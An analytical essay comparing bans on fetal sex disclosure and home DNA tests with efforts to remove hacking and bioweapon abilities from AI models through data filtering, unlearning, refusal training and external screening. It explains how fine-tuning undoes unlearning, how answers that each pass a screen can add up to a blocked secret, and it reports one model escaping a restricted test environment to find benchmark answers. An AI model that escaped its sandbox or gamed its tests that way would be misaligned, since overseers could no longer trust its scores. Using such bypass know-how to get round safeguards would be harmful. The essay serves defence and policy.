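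Consent is hard to verify because the picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The EU requires consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and a checkbox ticked by whoever uploaded the photo isn't evidence of any of these. A site could require the person in the photo to appear on live video and agree. Few customers who want a fake nude of a classmate would pass that check, so a business that required it would probably be very small.

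Filters also make mistakes, and the harm depends on what the service does after it blocks a request. Suppose a service receives a million requests to edit photos of people, 1% of them abusive, and its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks 9,500 abusive requests and 19,800 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless. That is acceptable if the service only refuses to make the edit. If it also closes users' accounts or reports them to the police, a person needs to review each case first.

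## What bans on fetal sex tests and home DNA tests achieved

India and South Korea banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus, to stop them from aborting girls, and France forbids people to have their DNA tested out of curiosity. In each case, a cheap, widespread technology reveals the banned information. Unlike the victim of a fake nude, who can complain and show the picture to the police, a pregnant woman who asks a doctor to tell her the sex from an ultrasound scan won't complain about the answer, and she has no such picture to show. The bans date from the 1980s and 1990s, so there has been time to see their results.

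### India's register of clinics

India legalised abortion on limited grounds in 1971, and tests that could reveal a fetus's sex arrived in 1975. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013) recount in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?* that the government banned sex tests in public hospitals in 1978, but private clinics could still offer them. The state of Maharashtra banned them in private clinics too in 1988. Parliament passed a national ban in 1994, which took effect in 1996, and extended it in 2002 to cover sex selection before conception.

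The act regulates prenatal testing as well as disclosure of the fetus's sex. According to the text in Supreme Court Observer's *Deficiencies under PCPNDT Act, 1994*, it covers procedures from ultrasound to taking the mother's blood for analysis, and limits where and why anyone may perform them. Clinics must register with a local authority, declare their ultrasound machines and record why they scanned each pregnant woman. Inspectors can check whether the forms are complete, even though they can't hear what doctors tell patients.

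Officials can then treat incomplete forms as the offence. In a Delhi case, *Dr. Aruna Jain Vs. Dr. VK Sehdev and Ors* (Indian Kanoon, 2025), an official suspended a hospital's registration because of gaps in its records, which the official took as a sign of hidden scans and abortions. That is a large inference, since busy staff also forget to fill in forms. In a petition reproduced in Supreme Court Cases, a doctors' society objected that the act treats minor clerical mistakes as crimes without proof of intent, and that suspending a licence when a court frames charges is too harsh. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2019. The doctors had a point, but if missing paperwork carried no penalty, a clinic that sold illegal scans would keep no paperwork.

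In a foreword to a collection of case law from the Maharashtra Judicial Academy, the judge D. Y. Chandrachud wrote that there were "few convictions" and that the act was difficult to implement because sex selection happens in private between doctor and client. Judges have sometimes opened cases on their own motion. *Judicial Response to the PC&PNDT Act* (Asian Centre for Human Rights, 2018) lists examples from Punjab in 2009 and Jharkhand in 2014.

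The Quint reported that one client paid 50,000 rupees for an illegal scan, when an ordinary one costs between 700 and 2,000. The maximum fine for a first offence is 10,000 rupees, so even a doctor certain to be fined would come out about 38,000 rupees ahead. Any deterrent has to come from prison, which can last up to three years, and from the loss of the doctor's licence. For example, a radiologist who earns 3 million rupees a year would give up 15 million if she lost her licence for five years, so a chance of punishment of about one in 300 per scan would be enough to outweigh the extra fee.

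But the punishment can come very late. Medical Dialogues' *Radiologist's licence suspended by Maharashtra Medical Council over PC PNDT Violation* (2025) describes a five-year suspension imposed six years after the radiologist's conviction.

If the price The Quint reported is typical, it is some evidence that the ban frightens doctors, because a service that every clinic offered would be unlikely to cost at least 25 times as much as a normal scan. But a high price mainly stops people who can't pay it. The Quint also mentions wealthy couples who travel to countries such as Thailand for the test, and doctors who hint at the sex without writing it down.

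### Did the Indian law save any girls?

India's census counts the number of girls for every 1,000 boys among children aged six or under. The natural figure is between 950 and 970. India's was 964 in 1971, 945 in 1991, 927 in 2001 and 914 in 2011. After the 2011 census, India's home secretary said that forty years of measures had had no impact.

Nandi and Deolalikar thought this was the wrong test, because the ratio might have fallen even further without the law. They needed a place where the national act changed nothing, and Maharashtra was one, since it already had a similar ban. They compared how the ratio changed there and in other states between the censuses of 1991 and 2001, using data on more than half a million villages and about 1,500 towns. One of their comparisons covers villages in districts along Maharashtra's border but leaves out the sub-districts right next to it:

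| Villages | Girls per 1,000 boys, 1991 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra (own ban since 1988) | 965.1 | 938.5 | −26.6 |
| Neighbouring states (national ban since 1996) | 989.0 | 982.2 | −6.8 |

If the neighbours would otherwise have followed Maharashtra's path, the effect of the national law is

(−6.8) − (−26.6) = 19.8 girls per 1,000 boys.

The estimate was almost the same, 19.9, after allowing for changes in literacy, caste, farmland, schools, roads and health services, though it was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Estimates ranged from 13.7 to 26.4 in the three larger rural samples, and the estimate for the sample of all towns was 13.9. In the smaller samples of towns, the estimates were positive but not statistically significant.

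The villages right at the border showed no significant effect either. Nandi and Deolalikar suggest that before 1996 couples in Maharashtra could cross into a neighbouring state for a scan. If so, Maharashtra's ban would have had little effect in these villages until the neighbouring states had one too, and sex ratios would then have improved on both sides at the same time.

The study's main weakness is that its comparison state, Maharashtra, did badly. Maharashtra had already had a ban for eight years when the national one began, yet its ratio fell faster than its neighbours' did. Nandi and Deolalikar treat this faster fall as what would have happened elsewhere without the new law. But scanning clinics may have spread faster in Maharashtra for reasons their data do not capture, and with only one comparison state, the study cannot separate the law's effect from other differences between Maharashtra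 and its neighbours.

A second possibility is that Maharashtra's ban lost its effect over time. Doctors might have stopped disclosing the sex in 1988 out of fear, then resumed when they saw that hardly anyone went to prison. The ratio would then have been unusually good in 1991 and worse by 2001, and that decline would make the national law look more effective than it was. Nandi and Deolalikar acknowledge that the evidence for parallel trends, the assumption their method relies on, is not fully conclusive. They also point to possible errors in the other direction. For example, if the national act led Maharashtra to enforce its own ban better, the true effect would be larger than their estimate.

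The estimate of at least 106,000 additional girls seems much too low for an effect of 13.7 girls per 1,000 boys. It would fit a population of about 7.7 million boys, but India had more than 70 million boys of that age outside Maharashtra in 2001. With that many boys, the effect would mean roughly a million additional girls, or about 200,000 for each year the law had been in force. Even that would not have prevented most sex selection. The International Economic Association's *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* cites an estimate that parents aborted 480,000 female fetuses a year between 1995 and 2005.

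The hospital study *Missing Girls in India*, by contrast, concludes that the act had little impact. It reports 855 girls born per 1,000 boys in the decade before the act and 865 in 2005. But the margin of error on each figure was about 40 or 50, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 855 to 875, a hospital would need records of about 118,000 births before the act and as many after it. The study also had no comparison group, so even precise figures would not have shown what would have happened without the act.

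A higher number of girls also doesn't show that the law did them good, because parents who wanted a son may neglect a daughter. One Health Trust (2014) found no significant effect on girls' infant mortality compared with boys', which is evidence against the worst outcome, that more girls died of neglect. It also found that the law had only slowed the decline in female births.

### South Korea's recovery

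South Korea banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987. Abortion was illegal there but common, according to Fox News' *South Korea relaxes ban on disclosure of fetal gender*. In 1990, three years into the ban, 116.5 boys were born for every 100 girls, according to Daum's *Why are Koreans not told their baby's sex?* That is about 858 girls per 1,000 boys, the measure used in India. By 2008 the ratio had almost returned to the natural level of about 106 boys per 100 girls, and it later fell to its lowest since 1990.

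Some demographers have credited the ban. Nandi and Deolalikar cite a 1995 article by Park and Cho, who argued that restrictions on sex tests in 1990 had worked. Doctors did face punishment. One of the people who challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008) was an obstetrician whose licence the authorities had suspended for revealing a fetus's sex. The high sex ratio in 1990 suggests that the ban had achieved little in its first three years, but tougher enforcement afterwards could still have had an effect.

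The rival explanation is that Koreans stopped caring whether they had a son. The court said in 2008 that the preference for sons had weakened, and doubted that telling parents the sex of the fetus still led to abortions. Schooling and higher incomes may have caused this change, as daughters became able to earn money and elderly parents depended less on sons.

India's experience complicates that account. Nandi and Deolalikar found that Indian villages where female literacy rose more tended to end up with fewer girls, probably because educated women have smaller families and a couple who want only two children have fewer chances to get a son. Development can apparently increase sex selection for a generation before reducing it. South Korea's ban may also have helped by limiting sex selection until attitudes changed.

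South Korea's ban applied to the whole country at once, so it allows no regional comparison like the one Maharashtra provides in India. A return to a normal ratio is weak evidence that a law worked, just as India's falling ratio is weak evidence that a law failed, because it is unknown what either ratio would have been without the law. Abolishing a ban can partly show this. If Korea's ratio stays near 105 now that parents can ask the sex early in pregnancy, the ban was probably no longer having an effect when it ended, though that would be little evidence of what it did in the 1990s.

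The ban ended in two stages. In 2008 the Constitutional Court held that a ban covering the whole pregnancy was excessive, since abortion late in pregnancy was dangerous and unlikely. Parliament then allowed disclosure after 32 weeks. In February 2024 the court struck down the remaining ban by six votes to three, as The Korea Times' *Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional* (2024) reported. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules Medical Law Prohibiting Fetal Gender Disclosure Before 32 Weeks*, the majority found that withholding the sex was not an appropriate way to protect fetal life and that it restricted parents' access to information too much. The same article reported that the three dissenters objected to removing a protection immediately with nothing to replace it. Parliament deleted the clause that December by 280 votes to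 none.

### France's mail-order tests

French law allows genetic tests only for a few purposes, such as medicine, research and criminal investigations. Anyone who carries out a test for another purpose risks a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros, and anyone who requests one risks a fine of 3,750 euros. France is the only EU country with such a ban, according to Pouzyreff's report to the Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à garantir le droit d'accès aux origines personnelles* (2026). People get round the ban by ordering kits from abroad and posting back saliva samples.

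According to justice ministry figures obtained by Pouzyreff, the courts handed down fewer than five convictions from 2020 to 2024 for all the offences of unauthorised genetic testing combined. If 100,000 people a year took a test, that is at most one conviction for every 125,000 tests. Even if everyone convicted had been a buyer who paid the full fine, the expected fine would have been at most three cents per test, on a kit that costs about 100 euros.

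The number of buyers is much less certain than the number of convictions. Pouzyreff gives 100,000 to 200,000 a year, citing a February 2019 publication by Inserm, the national medical research institute, but doesn't explain how Inserm arrived at the range. Two months before that publication, The Local's *French ban on home DNA testing can't stop the Christmas craze* (2018) reported a radio station's estimate that only 100,000 people in France had ever taken a home test. *Dépénaliser les tests génétiques pour protéger nos données* (2026), by CESE, a council that advises the government and parliament, puts current orders at 100,000 to 150,000 kits a year and the total so far at 1.5 to 2 million people. At that pace, reaching even the lower total would have taken at least ten years. These figures cannot all be right, but any of them would show that the law has failed to punish buyers.

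The state does not seem to have taken much interest in how often the ban was broken. In August 2023 a deputy, Ledoux, asked the health minister in *Tests génétiques récréatifs* how many offences the authorities had recorded among buyers and sellers. The question lapsed unanswered when parliament's term ended in June 2024.

The ban may still have reduced testing. It forbids advertising, and Pouzyreff notes that only foreign companies have the large databases needed to match relatives. Some people who would have bought a kit in a French pharmacy presumably never ordered one from America. Comparing test rates in France and neighbouring countries would be a reasonable way to estimate this effect, if the comparison adjusted for differences in interest in genealogy.

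Even a large reduction in testing would do little to protect family secrets, which is one of the ban's purposes. French women may give birth anonymously, and until 2022 sperm and egg donors could count on anonymity. A donor's child can identify the donor if one of the donor's relatives has taken a test. If 2 million French people are in the databases, about 3% of the population is. Suppose a donor has 30 relatives close enough to identify the donor, each with an independent 3% chance of being in a database. The chance that at least one of them is in a database is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%. If twice as many people had taken tests, it would be 84%. A law that halved testing would therefore still leave most donors identifiable. In India, by contrast, each scan that a doctor refuses can prevent an abortion, whatever other doctors do.

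In April 2026 CESE proposed legalising genealogical tests while keeping the bans on home medical tests and on tests that claim to establish ethnic origin. It argued that the present law sends French people's genetic data to companies beyond the reach of European data protection rules. Pouzyreff's bill would also have legalised genealogical tests for consenting adults, but the law committee rejected its main articles on 6 May. Karamanli, Allemand and colleagues (2026), who opposed the bill, had warned in *Amendement N°CL1* of upheaval for family ties and the rules on anonymous birth. Three days after the vote, Pouzyreff, Coggia and colleagues (2026) asked the full house to restore legalisation in *Amendement N° 15*.

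### Doctors are easier to watch than buyers

The Indian and Korean bans rely on a licensed intermediary, the doctor. A pregnant woman who wants to know the sex of her fetus normally needs a doctor with a scanner, and the authorities can find out who has one. Each doctor sees many patients, so suspending one licence can prevent hundreds of later disclosures. A doctor also has far more to lose than any single patient would pay.

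A French buyer of a home DNA test usually buys one kit, and would already have the result by the time the police learned of it. Fining him would prevent further tests only by deterring other people, and there are too few convictions to do that. The companies that perform thousands of tests are abroad, where French prosecutors have as little power over them as European regulators had over Clearview.

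France's ban seems to work well enough on the intermediaries it can reach. French doctors and laboratories need official approval to perform genetic tests, and the buyers in Pouzyreff's account go to foreign companies instead. The difference between the Indian and French results therefore probably has less to do with how strict the countries are than with whether the customer needs a local professional.

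Relying on intermediaries also has drawbacks. Rules on ultrasound machines burden doctors who use the machines to examine hearts and kidneys. Tabaie (2017) argues in *Stopping female feticide in India* that restricting ultrasound failed to stop sex selection and had an unintended consequence. Licensing is also a weak safeguard when the professional and the client both want to break the rule, as when a doctor takes 50,000 rupees to hint at the sex of a fetus.

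Technology can remove the intermediary. A newer prenatal test, the subject of the review *Sex selection and non‐invasive prenatal testing*, reads fragments of fetal DNA in the mother's blood and can reveal the sex without a scan. The Indian act already covers taking blood for this purpose. But people can send a blood sample to a laboratory in another country. A register of Indian ultrasound machines would then not help an inspector, just as a register of French laboratories does not help against saliva kits.

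## Removing a dangerous capability from a model

An Indian inspector can find the doctors who can reveal a fetus's sex, because each of them needs a scanner. The companies that can build the most capable AI models are even easier to find, because there are only a handful. A law could order them to build models that can't help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they may not be able to comply, because a general-purpose model picks up most of its abilities without anyone choosing them.

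Training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each error. Developers then *fine-tune* the model on smaller sets of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. To remove an ability, a developer can filter the training data, make the finished model "unlearn" what it knows, fine-tune it to refuse certain requests, or leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs.

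| Method | What it removes | What remains | Useful ability lost | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Most of the texts that teach the ability | Whatever the model can work out or read in the prompt | Some knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Survives a good deal of further training |
| Unlearning | The model's normal access to what it learned | Probably much of the knowledge itself | Some knowledge of neighbouring subjects | A little further training usually undoes it |
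| Refusal training | The model's readiness to answer | All the knowledge | Answers to harmless requests that look dangerous | A little further training usually undoes it |
| External screening | The public's access to the ability | The whole ability | Answers to harmless requests that the screen flags | Stays behind on the maker's servers |

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering information about biological threats out of training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To choose what to remove, they used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive areas of biology. Their software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42%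 of the main collection. The strict filter deleted everything flagged. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons, and did not test for actual weapons knowledge. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on subjects outside biology didn't fall.

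For an open-weight model, it matters more whether someone else can put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, in 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant, and withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best safeguards added to a finished model.

The attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the text to be harder to obtain. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection would probably take rarer expertise. That would be a serious obstacle for one person acting alone, but a much smaller one for a government laboratory that already employs the experts.

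Filtering also leaves the model able to understand what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool can therefore look up much of what its maker removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, points out the same limit. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people with a search engine could find the text without the model. This is a good answer when one document contains what they want, but not when the hard part is combining a hundred documents.

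A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this limit by filtering the model for everyone and giving vetted researchers a database of the missing documents. A vaccine laboratory could then still get the model's help with the filtered material.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the removed subjects, expecting this to make the knowledge even harder to restore. The documents made no clear improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the style of biology to guess better.

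### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents removes a lot of harmless text. An article on hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* in one sentence, and the word "virus" may refer to a disease or to software. A filter loose enough to keep such documents also lets through stray phrases that a model can learn from. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

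In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether it belongs to the forbidden subject. The training software can then keep the token as context without training the model to predict it, or replace it with a blank. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

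The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With the medical tokens blanked out, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computation to about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no visible effect on their knowledge of other sciences.

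The method worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the biggest open-weight models now have nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. The filter also made mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more borderline text, if the developer has enough computing power to make up for the harmless text lost.

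Neither study shows what a biologist would lose in practice. A model can become useless for one laboratory's work without its multiple-choice scores falling, and the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one in twelve training documents.

### Unlearning after training

Developers use *unlearning* to try to remove knowledge from a finished model without paying to train a new one. They collect texts to forget and texts to retain, run both through the model and record the internal values they produce. They then train the model further so that the texts to forget produce useless internal values, while the texts to retain produce nearly the same values as before. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the values for the texts to forget towards a random direction. Another, circuit breaking, pushes them away from their original direction.

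Circuit breaking works very well if judged only by a test score. O'Brien and colleagues got lower scores on the multiple-choice questions with it than with filtering. It also stopped models from using an answer that was in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. But its effect soon disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company could therefore undo the safeguard by accident when it trains the model on its own documents.

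Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to restore a model to the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size tested, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only a thirteenth as much text as a model trained with blanked-out tokens. It needed two-thirds as much as a model trained on filtered documents, a far smaller gap than O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies covered different subjects and used different unlearning methods, so the advantage of document filtering is less certain than *Deep Ignorance* alone would suggest.

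Unlearning is probably fragile because it mostly hides knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the fragility to training that teaches a model to suppress the target knowledge without removing it. Further training then only has to undo the suppression. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, likewise notes that a small amount of the "forgotten" data can quickly bring the rest back.

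Both papers propose sturdier methods. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure* restricts which parameters and neurons the unlearning may affect, so that it can't simply build a suppressor. This method clearly outperformed earlier unlearning methods, but those were weak, and a maker that released open weights would be relying on nobody finding a better way to restore the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues had more success when they applied circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data. Each method covered some of the other's weaknesses. Even so, none of the combinations withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information.

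### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise dangerous kinds of request and decline them. Developers collect such requests, pair them with polite refusals, and train the model on these pairs alongside harmless requests with normal answers. The training doesn't try to remove the model's knowledge of the dangerous subjects, which stays in its parameters.

This is enough to deter a casual chatbot user. It is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model, because existing methods have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Some makers hardly apply it to hacking requests. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026, it helped with cyberattack tasks without refusing, The Decoder reported.

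The useful ability lost here is answering harmless questions that look like dangerous ones. Filtering could make this loss worse, since a model that knows nothing about a subject may have trouble recognising it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse consumers' medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused hardly any more of the ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

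Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. If so, it can refuse a whole subject but can't make fine distinctions within it. Consistent with this, their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer that removed virology this way might get a model that can't tell a question about vaccines from one about weapons and must refuse both.

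### Screening from outside the model

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model it considered too good at hacking and biology to offer to the public without new safeguards. Anthropic added separate AI systems called classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. The classifiers also look for large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities.

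The ability remains in the model. On the same day, Anthropic offered a group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the screening lifted. This arrangement might satisfy a law against offering the public help with cyberattacks, but it would violate a law against building a model that can give such help.

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when its screening was on, but nobody tried to evade the screening in those tests. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around it and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepts that some people will probably always find ways past such safeguards, and aims to make this slow and expensive enough that it can catch them first.

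The screen was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected, because Anthropic chose to reroute most requests about biology and chemistry. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and the screen caught every one of them, biologists would lose the new model entirely, but the average could still be only 2%. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that the screen would reroute some legitimate work and that it expected fewer such cases over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

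Rerouting is still gentler than refusing, since the biologist gets an answer from a good model. The company can also switch the screen off for people it trusts, as it planned to do for a small number of biology researchers, and tighten the rules the day after someone finds a gap. None of this is possible once the weights are public, and a thief who copied them would have the unscreened model.

### Harmless answers that add up

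A screen that checks each answer separately can also fail even when it classifies every answer correctly. Several harmless answers about chemistry may let someone infer an answer that the screen would have blocked, just as two group averages can reveal one worker's stress score.

Theoretical work treats the forbidden answer as a secret and measures how much each reply reduces the user's uncertainty about it. Suppose the secret is one of about a million equally likely possibilities, or about 20 bits of information. If the screen ensures that no reply reveals more than half a bit beyond what earlier replies revealed, 40 replies can still be enough to disclose the whole secret. If the screen ignores earlier replies, fewer than 40 may be enough, as the stress scores show. Lowering the limit per reply makes the secret safer but the replies less informative to everyone with an innocent question.

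The sum overstates the danger in one respect, because building a weapon takes more than one secret, and a person who can ask the right 40 questions and put the answers together may not need much help. But it does mean a maker has to look at a user's whole history. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests. Business customers lose some of their privacy as a result. The maker also sees only what people ask its own models, not what they already knew or read elsewhere.

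### What Moonshot's filter left behind

Screening could not help Moonshot, which planned to let anyone download its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, which nobody had intended. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026; Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

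Moonshot compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version that had kept the security material. Each model had three attempts to exploit each of several recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the version with the material solved 90.5%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

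The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect was small compared with the improvement since K3. Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The other 47.7 points came from training that contained no hacking material, or none that Moonshot had recognised as such.

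AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports tests of the released Kimi model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to selected partners in June, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. So about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability, even though its developer had tried to reduce that ability.

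Hacking is hard to filter out of a model's training data because few of the skills it requires are specific to hacking. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, test a guess and try again. Fixing the flaw takes the same skills, and so does much ordinary programming. Deleting security texts from a coding model's training data is therefore rather like deleting a driver's sex from an insurer's formula, because the remaining data also contain the information. Those are also the data the developer most wants to keep. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

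However, Moonshot's experiment probably understates what filtering can do. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and Moonshot filtered only the added stages, so the new training could build on any hacking knowledge already in K3. A company that filtered from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might achieve a larger reduction. To test this, it would have to pay for a new model of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

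### Why biology may be different

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. They think it fails for general tendencies, such as being abusive, because a model needs no special facts to insult someone. Hacking falls in between, because it requires some facts about particular software, but a good programmer can work out many of them from the code.

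Most experimental results in biology can't be worked out by reasoning alone, so if a filter removes the publication that reports a result, a model has no obvious way to recover it. Feedback is also slower in biology than in programming. A program either runs or crashes within seconds, so a coding model can practise millions of times during training, whereas checking a guess about a virus takes a laboratory. Both differences suggest that filtering would reduce dangerous ability more in biology than in hacking.

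The two experiments don't prove this, because they differ in too many other ways. O'Brien and colleagues asked small models to recall facts, while Moonshot asked a model about 400 times larger to complete practical tasks. A small model filtered for hacking might also do badly on a quiz about hacking terms, and a very large model filtered for biology might work out the missing information by reasoning.

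Some evidence already supports the second possibility. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell in a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models did better than specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of the virus to predict, and predicting it is far from designing a dangerous virus. Still, if general reasoning can replace specialised training here, biology may come to resemble hacking as models improve, and a filter that worked in 2025 may work less well on a much stronger model.

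### Certifying that an ability is gone

A developer ordered to remove a capability from a model must also convince a regulator that it is gone. But if tests don't reveal the capability, that may only mean the testers didn't test well enough to find it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks can give only a lower bound on how badly the model might behave when someone else uses it.

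Repeating a test helps less than one might hope. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tester who makes 300 attempts and fails every time can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Suppose the rate is really one in 1,000. The tester would see no successes 74% of the time, but someone who made 5,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate of one in 1,000 can be high enough to be useful for hacking, where attempts take little effort and the attacker can see which one worked. It would matter much less in biology, where each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory.

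The calculation also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used. If someone finds a better way to prompt the model next year, it will do better on the same task, and the certificate will be wrong even though nobody has changed the model.

Scores can also be too high, as the trick of picking the longest answer shows. Agents with access to tools can inflate scores in other ways. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for breaking out of a restricted test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online. A regulator who saw only the score could not tell whether the model knew the answers or had looked them up.

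Moonshot aimed for an easier standard, which was not to release open weights that were better at hacking than the best existing models. Maier reports its claim that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. An outsider can check a standard like this by giving two models the same test, without having to prove that a capability is absent. But it lets every maker stay just behind the leader, so the hacking ability that anyone can download keeps rising. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, and found in December that the gap was broadly unchanged.

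No maker can therefore show that an ability is impossible to recover, but it can show that it filtered out specified material or that the model scored below a set limit on a specified test. If the legal threshold turns out to be wrong, the maker of a hosted model can retest the model and withdraw it, while the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

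## Laws that restrict dangerous AI capabilities

California, New York, Illinois and the EU require the largest AI developers to manage the risk that a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents. None of the main laws on advanced AI forbids a company from building such a model. Each law needs a *capability threshold*, which is the level of ability, measured directly or by a proxy, at which its duties begin. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

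### Four laws and what triggers them

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
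| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold (Goodwin, 2025). Besides the duties in the table, it requires certain developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that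 count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

An earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also exempted risks that come from information a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source. The exemption probably covers a model that repeats one published paper, but not one that combines a hundred papers into something new.

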